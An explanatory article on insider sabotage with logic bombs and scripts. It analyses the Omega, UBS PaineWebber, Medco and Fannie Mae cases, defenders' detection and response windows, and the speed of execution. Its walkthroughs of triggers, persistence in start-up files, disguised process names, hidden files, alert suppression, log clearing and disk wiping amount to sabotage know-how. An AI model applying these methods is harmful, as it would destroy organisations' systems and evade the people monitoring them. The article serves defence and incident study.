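# Insiders who used logic bombs and scripts to do damage at machine speed

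## What a logic bomb is, and how much time there is to stop one

A logic bomb is code that someone hides in a computer system to do harm when a set condition is met, such as a date or the removal of an employee's account. The entry *logic bomb* in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines it as code inserted on purpose that performs a malicious function when a specified condition is met. Unlike a computer virus, which copies itself from machine to machine, a logic bomb normally stays where its author put it. The author therefore needs a way to get it into the target system.

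Insiders figure heavily in the history of logic bombs. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who uses access the organisation gave them. Few of them attack with code. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Cappelli and colleagues, 2013) counted 49 cases in which the insider used some kind of programming, out of more than 700 collected by CERT, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Those 49 include cases of keystroke loggers and doctored source code, so logic bombs are rarer still. The most common technique in the 49 cases was to use access the attacker already had.

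### Trigger, payload, script

A logic bomb has a trigger, which checks whether a condition has been met, and a payload, which does the damage. The trigger may compare today's date with a stored one or look for a name in the staff records; TechTarget's *logic bomb* entry lists the deletion of an employee's record as a possible condition. A bomb triggered by the clock is also called a time bomb, and it can go off more than once. A payload can do damage without deleting anything. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, describes an insider who altered the employer's main product, a communications interface, so that it would insert the letter "i" at random into the data it carried. The change took effect more than six months after the insider had left.

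Logic bombs work much like ordinary scheduled tasks, which are jobs that start without anyone at the keyboard, such as a nightly backup. On Unix systems, a command called cron schedules them. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *Tasks* page, every scheduled task must contain a trigger that starts it and an action that it performs. A logic bomb has the same two parts, except that its action is harmful. A defender who searches for code that waits until a certain hour will find a lot of it, nearly all harmless. To identify a logic bomb, someone has to read what the code does and ask who wanted it there.

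A script is a short program that runs a list of commands without a person typing each one. It can be the payload of a logic bomb, but an insider can also start one by hand, without a trigger. A laid-off developer in the *Insider Threat Study* broke back into the former employer's network and ran a script that reset every password on it. The script did damage at machine speed without a logic bomb, meaning that the pace depended on the computer rather than on a person's typing or decisions.

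### Why one person can change a thousand machines

Administrators have privileged access, which lets them change or delete what ordinary users cannot. On Unix, the account with these rights is root. NIST's glossary entry for *privileged user* describes such a person as "authorized (and therefore, trusted)", meaning that they are trusted because they are authorised.

Some people need this much power, because an organisation with a thousand servers has to close the same security hole on all of them, preferably the same day. Google writes, in an account of how its operations became automatic, that making changes by hand is infeasible beyond a certain volume. In the early years its engineers kept a file that recorded what each machine was for. With that file and a tool that logged in to many machines in parallel, they could reboot every search machine in one go. Most commands of this sort required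 root on many machines. Somebody still had to be able to change the whole fleet, but Google later stopped anyone from doing so alone or without a record. It replaced the direct logins with a service that checked each person's permissions and logged every request, and colleagues had to review changes to the service itself.

Anyone can now rent the same ability. AWS's *Run commands at scale*, an instruction page from Amazon's cloud business, explains how to send one command to hundreds or thousands of machines, by default up to 50 at a time. The tool sends the command to one machine, waits for an acknowledgement, then sends it to two more and speeds up from there. It stops sending once too many machines report errors. These limits protect well against honest mistakes but much less against sabotage, because a successful deletion reports no error and the person who runs the command chooses the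 settings.

### Five phases

A destructive act of this kind begins with preparation, which lasts from the first step towards the attack until the code or command is ready. If the code has a trigger, it then lies dormant until the trigger condition is met. Execution runs from the first destructive command to the last, and repair is the work of getting systems and data back afterwards. Detection, when someone notices, can come at any point in this sequence, and most of what follows depends on when it comes. Other researchers have divided the act into similar stages. In *Identifying indicators of insider threats*, Claycomb, Huth and colleagues (2013) built timelines of sabotage cases and measured the intervals between marked points, such as the start of planning.

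One case from Keeney and colleagues shows all of the phases. A company reprimanded a Unix network administrator and disabled his accounts and remote access. On the next business day he came in to resign. Before doing so, he got to a restricted workstation, logged in as root and planted a time bomb. It lay dormant for several days and then deleted all the files on three servers. An outside consultant took five days to repair the damage. Two days later, the files vanished again. The consultants didn't find the script until their second visit. It was on three file servers and ran at 3 a.m. every Wednesday. The company put its loss at $237,550.

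The first time, the company detected the damage but not the bomb, so it restored the files and left the trigger in place. A coworker had known earlier about a backdoor (an unauthorised way in) that gave root access from any of twenty workstations, but the company learned of it only during the investigation.

### The condition for stopping the harm

The time window runs from the first sign someone could have noticed until the harm can no longer be prevented or undone. Two delays use it up. The detection delay, $D$, is the time from that first sign until somebody does notice. The response delay, $R$, is the time from noticing until somebody has halted the act. With $W$ for the window, defenders can stop the harm only if

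$$D + R < W.$$

People who guard buildings have long reasoned this way. The US Defense Department's design criteria for electronic security systems, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), describe an intruder whom barriers delay for slightly over eight and a half minutes. If the guards take eleven minutes to arrive, the intruder reaches the target and has time to damage it, but if they take five, they can intervene with the same barriers in place.

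In *Time-based security explained*, the security writer Winn Schwartau (1998) applied the idea to computer networks and offered formulas for practitioners. His rule is that protection time must exceed detection time plus reaction time. Since nobody can say how long a firewall will hold, he advises setting protection time to zero and asking how much damage an attacker could do during detection and reaction. In his example, an alarm goes off after ten seconds and takes two minutes to reach someone, who needs five minutes to get to a keyboard and two more to fix the problem. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. The example doesn't include insiders, but a protection time of zero fits them best, because an administrator already has access. Schwartau also says that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

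For a logic bomb the most useful refinement comes from nuclear security. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, treats an attack as a path with several points at which a sensor or a guard might notice the intruder. A point is timely if the response takes less time than the intruder still needs. The last timely one is the critical detection point, and anything that detects the intruder later cannot prevent the act. The chance of interrupting the attack therefore depends on the timely points alone:

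$$P_I = 1 - (1 - P_1)(1 - P_2)\cdots(1 - P_K),$$

where $P_1$ to $P_K$ are the chances of detection at each of the $K$ timely points. Suppose a review of new code has a 30% chance of catching a bomb, and a separate audit of scheduled tasks has another 30%. Together they give 51%. Now add a perfect alarm that sounds when the files begin to disappear. If the payload finishes before anyone can react, the figure is still 51%.

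The condition can also fail when the attacker is in no hurry. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) found 150 hacking and malware incidents in a public database with an exact time to discovery. The average was about 198 days. Four of the incidents also had an exact time for how long the attackers took to get data out, which ranged from two days to two months. In all four, the data was gone before the victim knew. These were not specifically insider cases, and the database includes many thefts, which thieves try to hide. People discover mass deletion quickly, though often because nothing works any more.

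### How long execution takes

Three quantities determine how long the execution phase lasts: the number of targets $N$, the seconds $s$ each one takes, and the number $p$ the attacker can handle in parallel.

$$T = \frac{N \times s}{p}$$

An administrator who logs in to each of 1,000 servers and types the commands might need two minutes per server, or about 33 hours without a break. A loop, meaning a script that repeats the same command for every name on a list, might need one second per server and finish in about 17 minutes. If the code is already on every server and all the clocks reach the set time together, the whole fleet takes as long as one server. The bomb at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber worked this way.

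Ordinary management tools fall between the loop and the bomb. Ansible, a widely used one, works on five machines at a time by default, and Red Hat suggests 50 or 100 if the controlling computer can handle that many. The last column of the table uses Schwartau's figure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds for the time before anyone manages to intervene.

| Method | Seconds per server | In parallel | Time for 1,000 servers | Servers lost after 9 min 10 s |
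|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 120 | 1 | 33 h 20 min | 4 |
| Loop | 1 | 1 | 16 min 40 s | 550 |
| Management tool, 5 at a time | 1 | 5 | 3 min 20 s | 1,000 |
| Management tool, 50 at a time | 1 | 50 | about 20 s | 1,000 |
| Code already on every server | any | 1,000 | as long as one server | 1,000, if one server takes less than 9 min 10 s |

The one-second figure is a round number. Deleting a large disk takes longer, but this matters less because a loop can start the deletion on one server and move to the next without waiting for it to finish. Automation has shortened other work by this much. Moving one of Google's advertising databases to a standby machine took 30 to 90 minutes by hand, but under 30 seconds in 95% of cases after engineers automated the job.

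The table shows that the damage depends on more than speed. Someone who kills the loop after five minutes still saves 700 servers. Wiping the servers by hand takes 33 hours, but that gives defenders more time only if somebody is watching. The job fits inside Schwartau's 64-hour weekend with about 31 hours to spare, so a patient person at a keyboard could, in principle, wipe them all before Monday.

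Automation changes $s$ and $p$, and therefore the execution phase, but it need not shorten anything else. Preparation may well take longer, since somebody has to write the code and ought to test it. Dormancy lasts as long as the author decides, and a colleague may find the file at any point during it, as happened at the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Automation doesn't speed up the warning signs around the insider either. *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*, by Flynn, Clark and colleagues, reports that 57% of the sabotage cases with usable dates began within 60 days before or after the insider's departure or notice of resignation. An employer generally knows those dates.

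Repair depends mostly on whether good copies of the data survive. In another of Keeney and colleagues' cases, a former employee used a shared administrator account to delete essential parts of a database. The attacker didn't need automation because there was only one target. The backups happened to be faulty, and 115 people spent 1,800 hours recovering and re-entering the data.

Automated execution may leave too little time to stop an attack, whether a person started it or an AI agent, which is an AI model that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions on a computer system. Alternatively, there may have been enough time in most cases before the first destructive command, but nobody used it.

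## 1996 to 2002: Omega Engineering and UBS PaineWebber

### Omega Engineering

A logic bomb emptied the main server at Omega Engineering 161 days after its first known test. Omega made industrial measuring devices for customers such as NASA and the US Navy. Judge Sloviter (2001) set out the trial evidence in *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd*, a federal appeals court opinion. Lloyd had worked at Omega's plant in Bridgeport, New Jersey, since 1985 and had built its network. Witnesses described him as abusive towards colleagues. Omega moved him out of a supervisor's post in 1995 and fired him on 10 July 1996.

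Three weeks later, on 31 July, the first worker to log on saw a message about the server "fixing" itself, and then it crashed. About 1,200 programs were gone, including those that ran the manufacturing machines. *Case Study of Insider Sabotage* (Gaudin, 2000) explains the six lines of code responsible. The first line let the rest run on any date after 30 July. The next three reached the server's disk, logged in as user 12345, who had full rights and no password, and moved to a shared folder. The fifth deleted every file, using a Microsoft program altered to display "fixing" instead of "deleting". The sixth purged the deleted files so that nobody could find them on the disk again.

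Greg Olson, of the data-recovery firm Ontrack, ran the six lines on a copy of the server with its clock at various dates. Up to 30 July nothing happened, and on 31 July everything disappeared. He also found three earlier versions, dated 21 February, 21 April and 30 May. The February and April versions deleted only a test folder, but the May version matched the final code. The U.S. Department of Justice said that Lloyd had stayed late on those three evenings and restored the data after testing. Sloviter is more careful: the time cards showed late work on those dates or a few days before. (21 April 1996 was a Sunday.)

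Omega could have recovered from the deletion with a backup, but in late June Lloyd had told staff to keep their files only on the server. Computerworld's *The Omega Files* (2000) reports that on 1 July he took the backup tapes from the personnel department and never returned them. In August, Secret Service agents found two erased backup tapes at his house, and Olson later found the six lines on one of Lloyd's hard drives.

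The defence argued that others could have done it, and one witness conceded that at least seven employees had full rights on the server. The jury convicted Lloyd in May 2000. The trial judge ordered a new trial because a juror had seen a news report about an unrelated virus, but the appeals court reinstated the verdict. Lloyd received three years and five months in prison, as CIOL reported in *Computer programmer sentenced in NJ sabotage case*. Omega put its loss at more than $10 million and laid off 80 people.

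Keeney and colleagues open their study with an unnamed case that matches this one, including the loss and the layoffs, and the longest prison term they report, 41 months, is Lloyd's. They add that he got the tapes by intimidating the personnel manager, who was already involved in plans to fire him.

### UBS PaineWebber: the bonus and the bet

Less than six years after Omega lost one server, a logic bomb hit more than a thousand at once at UBS PaineWebber, an American brokerage owned by the Swiss bank UBS.

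Roger Duronio was a Unix system administrator at UBS PaineWebber's offices in Weehawken, New Jersey, with a base salary of $125,000 and a possible bonus of up to $50,000. On Friday 22 February 2002, the company paid him a bonus of $32,500. His manager, Rajeev Khanna, testified that Duronio came into his office red-faced that day and said he would start packing unless he got a written contract for more money by the end of the day. Gaudin (2006), in *Ex-Boss Describes Sys Admin's Anger During PaineWebber Sabotage Trial*, reports that Khanna took the demand to his own superior and to the personnel department. When Khanna later walked Duronio back to his desk, Duronio's things were already packed in a box.

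By the prosecution's account, the bomb was already on the servers when Duronio handed in his ultimatum. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002), which describes the indictment, dates the start of his work on the code to about November 2001. Duronio didn't yet know the size of his bonus, but he had reason to expect a poor one. Khanna testified that the bonus pool had shrunk by the autumn, and that Duronio, who managed a few people himself, had taken part in some of the conversations about paying them less. Khanna also rated him as satisfactory and had got him a $10,000 raise in 2000, so he was not an obvious problem employee.

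Duronio went straight from the office to a broker to buy put options on UBS shares. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value when the share price falls. He bought 318 contracts, each covering 100 shares, for $21,762, or about 68 cents a share. He made his last purchase on Friday 1 March, and all the contracts expired on 15 March. One broker testified that Duronio had talked angrily about getting even. Another had warned him that the bet was risky, but Duronio insisted that the shares would plummet within days.

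At 9:30 a.m. on Monday, 4 March 2002, when the New York stock market opened, the bomb began deleting files, but UBS's share price held steady. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006), Duronio lost his whole stake, which trial testimony put at $23,000.

### The four parts of the bomb

Keith Jones, the government's forensic expert, later showed his trial slides at a security conference. *Smoke ‘em Out* (Belani and Jones, 2007), the talk he gave there, divides the bomb into a trigger, a payload, a delivery mechanism that gets it onto the target machines, and a persistence mechanism that starts it again after a reboot.

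The trigger was a small program that ran continuously on each server and checked the clock. It was named rpc.logd, which looks much like rpc.lockd, a real Unix service that keeps two users from changing the same file at once. It was visible in the list of running programs but attracted no attention among the others.

Duronio's payload was a renamed copy of the standard command for removing files, which every Unix machine already had. An analyst who reviewed the evidence wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that the code ran the command with options that made it work through every folder from the top of the file system down without asking for confirmation. Gaudin (2006) reports in *Forensics Expert Attempts To Link UBS Attack And Defendant* that the trigger was 25 lines long, and other accounts put the complete code at 50 to 70 lines.

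A script installed the logic bomb by going through a list of machines and sending eight commands to each in turn. These commands copied the trigger over twice under different names, made the renamed copy of the deletion command, added a few lines to a start-up file, started one copy of the trigger immediately and scheduled the other for 9:30 on 1 March. If each command took one second, the script would have needed about two and a quarter hours for a thousand servers. An administrator could use almost the same script to install a security update.

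The lines added to the start-up file made the trigger persist across reboots. Each time the server restarted, they checked that the trigger was present and launched it. The second copy was due to start at 9:30 on 1 March. Without the added lines, a reboot between then and 9:30 on 4 March would have removed both copies from memory and accidentally saved that server.

Planting the code on a thousand servers, at a few seconds each, was slow compared with the deletion that followed. But Duronio could do it during working hours or from home, while everything still worked and nobody had a reason to look. By the time of execution, every server had its own trigger and payload and needed no further instruction from him or a central machine.

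### From Friday to exactly 9:30 on Monday

Jones's slides include a flow chart of the trigger, in which the program checks four conditions in order. If a condition is not met, the program pauses for a set time before it checks again.

| Question | Pause if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is it March, April or May? | 10 days |
| Is it Monday? | 1 day |
| Is it 9:00 a.m. or later? | 1 hour |
| Is it 9:30 a.m. or later? | 1 minute |

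If all four answers are yes, the program deletes every file. The pauses shorten as the date approaches, so the program uses almost no computing power even though it may have to run for months.

This design is simple but imprecise. Suppose the delivery script reached a server at 3:15 p.m. The copy that started immediately would wake at 3:15 p.m. on later days too, including Monday 4 March, and would begin deleting nearly six hours after the market had opened. Early-morning starts had the same problem to a lesser degree. A copy that woke at 8:45 a.m. that Monday would pause for an hour and begin deleting at 9:45.

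The ten-day pause could cause a worse problem. Depending on when a copy was installed, its last pause ended on some day from 1 to 10 March. Six of those ten days fall after Monday the 4th, and a copy that resumed on any of the six would have waited until the next Monday, 11 March. The options expired on the 15th, so a strike a week late would have left the share price four days to fall.

The scheduled copy avoids all of this. The following sequence is reconstructed from the trial slides, not from testimony. The copy starts at 9:30 on Friday 1 March. Because March has already begun, it skips the ten-day pause. It takes the one-day pause three times, ending at 9:30 each time.

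| Server's clock | March to May? | Monday? | 9:00 or later? | 9:30 or later? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 1 March, 9:30 | yes | no | not reached | not reached | pauses one day |
| Saturday 2 March, 9:30 | yes | no | not reached | not reached | pauses one day |
| Sunday 3 March, 9:30 | yes | no | not reached | not reached | pauses one day |
| Monday 4 March, 9:30 | yes | yes | yes | yes | deletes every file |

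As printed on the slide, the delivery script stores the scheduled copy in one system folder but sets the scheduler to run it from another. If the real script contained that mistake, the scheduled copy would normally have failed to start. The mistake is probably only in the slide, because Jones concluded that deletion began at 9:30 on more than 1,000 machines. Copies that a script had started one after another, at scattered minutes of the hour, would not have started deleting at the same time.

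Jones also found that the trigger was set to delete everything at 9:30 every Monday in March, April and May. The bomb had been on the disks for at least ten days, so a backup made in that period could easily contain the trigger and the altered start-up file. Anyone who restored such a backup in full, without knowing what to look for, would have reinstalled the bomb, and it would have gone off again the following Monday. None of the trial accounts mentions a second attack.

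### The damage, and why the figures differ

Dark Reading's *Let The UBS Trial Be A Warning To You* describes technical staff who went without sleep on conference calls with IBM and at least 400 employees who dropped their other work to help. The company had no backups for 20% of its servers. Brokers were offline for between a day and three weeks, depending on how badly the bomb had damaged their machines, how remote the branch was and whether anyone could find the tapes. The SANS analyst recalls a brokerage that traded with pen and paper for more than a day.

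UBS spent $3,146,289 on the clean-up, according to a breakdown that an assistant vice president who had tracked the bills gave the jury. Nearly two thirds of it, $1,987,036, went to technical consultants, mostly IBM staff who travelled to the branches to repair servers. Hardware cost $898,780, some of it refurbished because it arrived sooner, and investigators cost $260,473. Duronio argued on appeal that the court should have deducted the value of the new computers because UBS had kept using them. Judge McKee (2009), writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Roger Duronio*, rejected this argument. UBS has never published how much business it lost, so $3.1 million is a minimum for its total loss.

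Accounts differ on how many computers the bomb hit. Jones, who examined the evidence for the court, concluded that it had deleted files on "over 1,000" computers, and the Justice Department put the number at about 1,000 of some 1,500 networked computers in the branches. Gaudin reported from the trial that about 2,000 servers went down. *Smoke ‘Em Out* (2007), Belani and Jones's handout for the conference talk, suggests where the larger number came from. It says that the company's network had "over 2,000 important servers" and that the bomb disabled a large number of them. Reporters probably mistook the size of the whole network for the number of servers disabled. The double installation may have added to the confusion, since two copies on each of a thousand servers make 2,000 copies, and the SANS analyst writes of several thousand copies. His account also misdates the resignation by several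 months, so it deserves less weight on details like these.

The reported number of brokers also varies, from 8,000 to 17,000. Gaudin reports that about 8,000 brokers couldn't trade for a day or more and that 9,000 other workers couldn't use their desktop computers, so fewer than half of these 17,000 people were brokers.

### Forty people with one password

The defence's best argument relied on testimony from UBS's own staff. Elvira Maria Rodriguez, a manager in the company's IT department, testified that about 40 system administrators shared one root password. They also left their desks still logged in as root, so anyone who sat down could do anything. Duronio's lawyer, Chris Adams, argued that somebody else could therefore have planted the bomb and left a false trail to his client.

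A shared administrator password makes an insider hard to trace. The computer records that root copied a file or changed a setting, but if forty people can use the root account, the record doesn't show which of them did it. Unix partly solves this by letting administrators log in under their own names and then switch to root, and it records who switched and when. Jones relied on these records. His slides show the user rduronio logging in to a central server at 3:08 p.m. and a switch to root at 3:09. But the records can identify the wrong person if someone else knows an administrator's personal password, or if a colleague uses a root session that an administrator left open.

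The prosecution therefore needed evidence from outside the company's servers. Duronio's internet provider, Verizon, recorded when his home connection was in use. UBS's remote-access system recorded connections from his home address under his user name, and investigators could follow those connections further in the server logs. An administrator with root access can rewrite the logs on a server he controls, but not those of a telephone company. Belani and Jones concluded that logs outside the insider's control had been key to solving the case.

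The Secret Service had also searched Duronio's house. Jones found the trigger's code on two of the home computers, and agents found a printout of it on the bedroom dresser. This evidence is stronger than anything in the logs, because someone who used Duronio's password at the office could have imitated him on the network but would still have had to plant the printout in his bedroom.

Adams also called the code "unsophisticated and sophomoric" and said it was most likely a prank. The defence blamed a particular co-worker. It also complained that UBS and a contractor had destroyed the hard drives of one of Duronio's former colleagues, which might have held evidence. The trial court found that UBS and the contractor had acted without the government's knowledge, and the appeals court agreed that the destruction was no ground for dismissing the case.

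On 19 July 2006 the jury found Duronio guilty of computer fraud and securities fraud and acquitted him of two counts of mail fraud. The code was anonymous, but the options were traceable to Duronio, who had bet on a collapse in the share price within days. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of the recommended range, and ordered him to repay $3.1 million. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence in 2009.

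Shared passwords also create a problem before any crime takes place. When one administrator leaves, the others have to change the password, or the person who left can still log in. Keeney and colleagues had information on this for 26 of their cases, and in 65% of those the employer had not changed its shared passwords. Changing them would have made no difference at UBS. Khanna escorted Duronio out of the building on 22 February, and even if the company had locked every account and changed every password that afternoon, the triggers would have kept running, because a logic bomb already in place doesn't depend on its author's access.

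### Seconds of deletion, months of preparation

Nobody seems to have published how long the deletion took in either case. Gaudin writes that the Omega bomb did its work in "a few seconds", and Computerworld reported that the programs vanished "in an instant", but these are journalists' descriptions, not measurements. For UBS, Jones concluded that the bomb "began" deleting files at 9:30, and the Justice Department uses the same verb. The SANS analyst's "blink of an eye" fits the start, when all the triggers fired together, but doesn't establish when the last file was deleted.

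Every server ran its own payload, so the whole attack lasted as long as the slowest server needed. As an illustration, a server with 200,000 files that deleted 500 a second would have finished in just under seven minutes. A larger or slower machine could have taken much longer, but it would have stopped being useful long before the end, because the command deleted the system's own programs along with the data.

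In principle, a quick reaction could have saved some files. Somebody would have had to recognize within a minute or two that this was sabotage and not a fault, and then cut the power to servers in about 370 branch offices. A shutdown command sent centrally might not have worked on machines that were deleting their own software. Each trigger used its own server's clock, so if the West Coast servers had kept local time, those branches would have had three hours to switch them off after the failure in New York. But nobody has reported a staggered failure, so presumably all the servers ran on New York time and no region had an early warning.

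The earlier phases were far longer.

| | Omega Engineering | UBS PaineWebber |
|---|---|---|
| First known step | test run, 21 February 1996 | work on the code, about November 2001 |
| First known step to execution | 161 days | three to four months |
| Code in place before execution | at least 161 days, according to Olson | at least 10 days, perhaps two months |
| Departure to execution | 21 days | 10 days |
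| Execution | not measured | not measured |

The two-month figure in the table comes from the SANS analyst, who says the bomb went out to the servers just before New Year, when most of the technical staff were on holiday. For the prosecution's version to hold, the bomb only had to be on the servers by 22 February.

These intervals gave time to stop the harm only if there was something to notice, and here the two companies differ. Omega had a physical warning. Its backup tapes were missing for 30 days before the crash, and Lloyd, who had taken them, no longer worked there for the last 21. In June his supervisor had been worried enough to ask him to give three other people access to the server, but he never did. After dismissing him, Omega didn't hire another administrator, and nobody checked the server or made a new backup. A fresh backup kept away from that server would have limited the harm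 to a morning's disruption instead of a $10 million loss, even if no one ever found the six lines of code.

At UBS the human signs were weaker. Many people ask for more money, and few of those who resign angrily have planted malicious code. The broker who listened to Duronio talk about getting even had no way to know about the servers. The technical signs were stronger, but someone had to look for them. More than a thousand machines were running the same unfamiliar program, and each had a changed start-up file. Comparing any branch server with a clean installation would have shown both. Until the morning of 1 March, each server's scheduler also held a waiting job, which any of the roughly forty people with the root password could have listed.

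## 2003 to 2009: the Medco and Fannie Mae bombs, found before they did damage

### Medco Health: a birthday and a coding error

An administrator at Medco Health Solutions, an American company that managed prescription drug benefits, found a colleague's logic bomb before it destroyed anything. By then the bomb had been on the servers for 15 months, and its first trigger date had passed.

Yung-Hsun Lin was a system administrator at Medco's office in Fair Lawn, New Jersey. In 2003 Medco separated from its parent, the drug company Merck, and prepared to lay off some of its administrators. Computerworld reports that Lin discussed the layoffs with co-workers by email in September and wrote in October that he was unsure whether he would survive them. Early in October he altered scripts on Medco's servers and added code to wipe more than 70 of the servers on 23 April 2004, his birthday. The U.S.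 Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey dated this to 3 October in *Systems Administrator Arrested on Indictment Charging Him with Setting Computer “Logic Bomb”* (2006) and to 2 October in *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting “Logic Bomb”* (2008). Medco made the layoffs on 6 October. Lin kept his job, but he left the bomb in place and changed it again in November.

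The servers held billing data, subscriber lists and the company's payroll. They also held the Drug Utilization Review, a database that pharmacists checked before dispensing a medicine to see whether it conflicted with anything else the patient was taking. The indictment therefore included a second charge, of potentially impairing medical care, but Lin pleaded guilty to a single count of transmitting code to cause damage.

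The bomb failed to go off on 23 April 2004 because its code contained an error. Between 20 and 22 September, Lin corrected the error and set the trigger for his next birthday, 23 April 2005. On New Year's Day 2005, another administrator investigating a system error found the bomb inside other scripts, and Medco's security staff disabled it. The judge sentenced Lin to 30 months in prison and ordered him to pay Medco $81,200.

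Nobody at Medco noticed the bomb in the 204 days before its first trigger date, and only an error in Lin's code stopped it from wiping the servers that day. Lin evidently tested his code less than Lloyd, who had tried out his bomb three times on Omega's live server before relying on it. Medco had 15 months to find the code, the same period, from October 2003 to January 2005, that the prosecutor told the sentencing hearing Lin had had to remove it.

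The U.S. Attorney's releases don't describe the system error on New Year's Day. If the bomb caused it, mistakes in Lin's code first kept the bomb from going off and later led to its discovery.

### Fannie Mae: an afternoon with root access

The logic bomb at Fannie Mae lasted only five days. The company buys mortgages and bundles them into securities for investors. It owned or guaranteed about $3 trillion in home loans at the time, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Former Fannie Mae worker accused of planting virus* (2009).

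Rajendrasinh Makwana worked for about three years as a Unix engineer at Fannie Mae's data centre in Urbana, Maryland, employed by a contractor, OmniTech. The fullest account of what he did is *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement by the FBI agent Jessica Nye from January 2009, which refers to Fannie Mae as "ABC".

Around 10 October 2008, Makwana wrote a script that changed settings on the Unix servers without his supervisor's permission. Nye states that it was not malicious. Fannie Mae let him keep writing scripts but barred him from sending them to the servers. He still had root access, so the ban seems to have been an instruction rather than a technical barrier. Two weeks later, the company dismissed him over the same incident.

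| Friday 24 October 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 to 1:30 p.m. | A manager tells Makwana that this is his last day |
| about 2:00 p.m. | Makwana emails OmniTech about the dismissal |
| 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | Fannie Mae tells him to return his badge and laptop by the end of the day |
| 2:53 p.m. | His user name logs in to a development server from his laptop and gains root access |
| 3:01 to 3:32 p.m. | The same user name browses the web from the same laptop |
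| about 4:30 p.m. | Last recorded activity on the laptop |
| about 4:45 p.m. | He hands in the badge and laptop |
| late evening | The procurement department closes his computer access |

Engineers write and test code on a development server before moving it to the production servers that do the company's real work. The logs show that the destructive files were created and edited on the development server under Makwana's user name after the login at 2:53. The last activity on the laptop came 97 minutes after that login, and he spent part of that time on the web.

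He may have begun to plan earlier. The manager thought he didn't seem surprised by the dismissal, and around that time he emailed relatives in India, telling them not to return to the United States. After the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the case in *Insiders* in February 2009, one reader commented that nobody could have worked all this out within a few hours of losing the job. But he wrote scripts for these servers every day and already knew how to reach all of them. The folder with the files was missing from a copy of the server made on 21 October and present in one from the 25th, which fits the logs.

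Inman (2009) notes that Makwana kept using the company laptop for more than three hours after Fannie Mae fired him. His access was not cut off sooner because the procurement department controlled computer access for contractors' staff. The manager who dismissed him, the people who wanted the laptop back and the people who could close his account all worked to separate timetables, and the only deadline anyone gave him was the end of the day.

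If Fannie Mae had closed Makwana's account at 1:30, he could not have used it to log in at 2:53. Schneier makes the same point and counts prompt closure among the little things that go a long way. The log times suggest that it would have prevented the attack, or at least forced Makwana to act before he knew he was leaving. Prompt closure could not have helped UBS PaineWebber, where the bomb was already in place. An open account also contributed to the Akhter brothers' case in 2025.

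### What the script would have done

Makwana added his code to a legitimate script that ran automatically on a production server at 9:00 every morning and checked that all the servers could still reach their shared storage by two separate paths. He put his lines at the bottom, below about a page of blank lines, so that anyone who opened the file would probably think it ended with the familiar commands. The other files stayed on the development server in a folder called ".soti", which ordinary Unix file listings leave out because its name begins with a dot.

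Each morning the extra lines were to copy one small file from the development server and run it. That file checked the date and stopped unless it was 31 January 2009. On that day, as Nye describes it, the code would have gone through these steps:

1. Block all alerts from the monitoring system for 61 minutes, so that engineers would receive no warning about any machine.
2. Close logins to the production server from which the attack ran, and to that server's backup.
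3. Make a list of the production, contingency and backup servers, and start the destructive script on all of them.
4. On each server, disable logins, clear the logs and cut off the appliance that managed the root password. Anyone who tried to log in would have seen the words "Server Graveyard".
5. Overwrite the data with zeros, which would also have destroyed the backup software, and remove the "High Availability" software that helps to keep critical servers running when something fails.
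6. Switch the servers off and disable the function for switching them on remotely, so that somebody would have had to go to the data centre.

The script would then have run again from another server, in case the first run had missed some machines, and finally erased the machine it was running on.

The first two steps make it harder for anyone to intervene in time, though they destroy no data themselves. People take longer to notice the attack when alerts are blocked, and longer to respond once they know about it because logins are closed. 31 January 2009 was also a Saturday, when fewer people would have been at work to notice.

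Nye doesn't estimate how long the destruction would have taken. To reach 4,000 servers one after another within the 61 minutes, the script would have had to start on a new one every 0.9 seconds, which is feasible if it didn't wait for each server to finish. The overwriting itself would have been slower than the deletions at Omega and UBS, because zeros have to be written over every part of the disk. To take an invented but plausible example, a 300-gigabyte disk that accepts 60 megabytes a second needs 83 minutes. An engineer in the data centre could have saved a good deal of data by pulling the plugs at 9:10, but probably no one would have understood what was happening by then.

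An analyst writing about the UBS bomb for SANS called the UBS and Fannie Mae cases "eerily similar", except that Duronio's bomb went off. Duronio had also put a complete bomb on every server in advance, whereas Makwana's code was to spread from one place on the day of the attack. Until then, Makwana's attack depended on a few lines in one script and one folder on another server. His colleagues had far fewer places to find it by chance, but anyone who did could disarm it by deleting a few files.

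Makwana's program might also have failed by itself. Nye's affidavit mentions no trial run like Olson's on a copy of the Omega server, and Makwana had little chance to test a program for thousands of machines in one afternoon. Lin corrected his code five months after it failed, but Makwana could not have done the same because his access ended that evening.

### Found on the fifth day

On Wednesday 29 October a senior Unix engineer, whom Nye calls SK, had the storage script open and scrolled down past the blank lines. Nye writes that he did so "only by chance", but doesn't say why he was looking at the file. Fannie Mae took the script out of use the same day, locked down access to the servers and searched for other malicious code. By about a week after the attack, staff had checked all the servers and all the legitimate scripts twice. The company with the weekly 3 a.m. time bomb in Keeney and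 colleagues' study had not taken this precaution.

The early discovery also preserved the logs that recorded Makwana's login, which the bomb would have cleared. SK could therefore look up who had been on the development server on 24 October. Only ten to twenty people had access to the production server where the altered script ran. The user name and the laptop's network address both pointed to Makwana, and temporary files on the laptop had odd one-letter names, such as ".x", much like those of the destructive scripts. Prosecutors had needed telephone company records and a printout from Duronio's bedroom to link him as closely to his attack.

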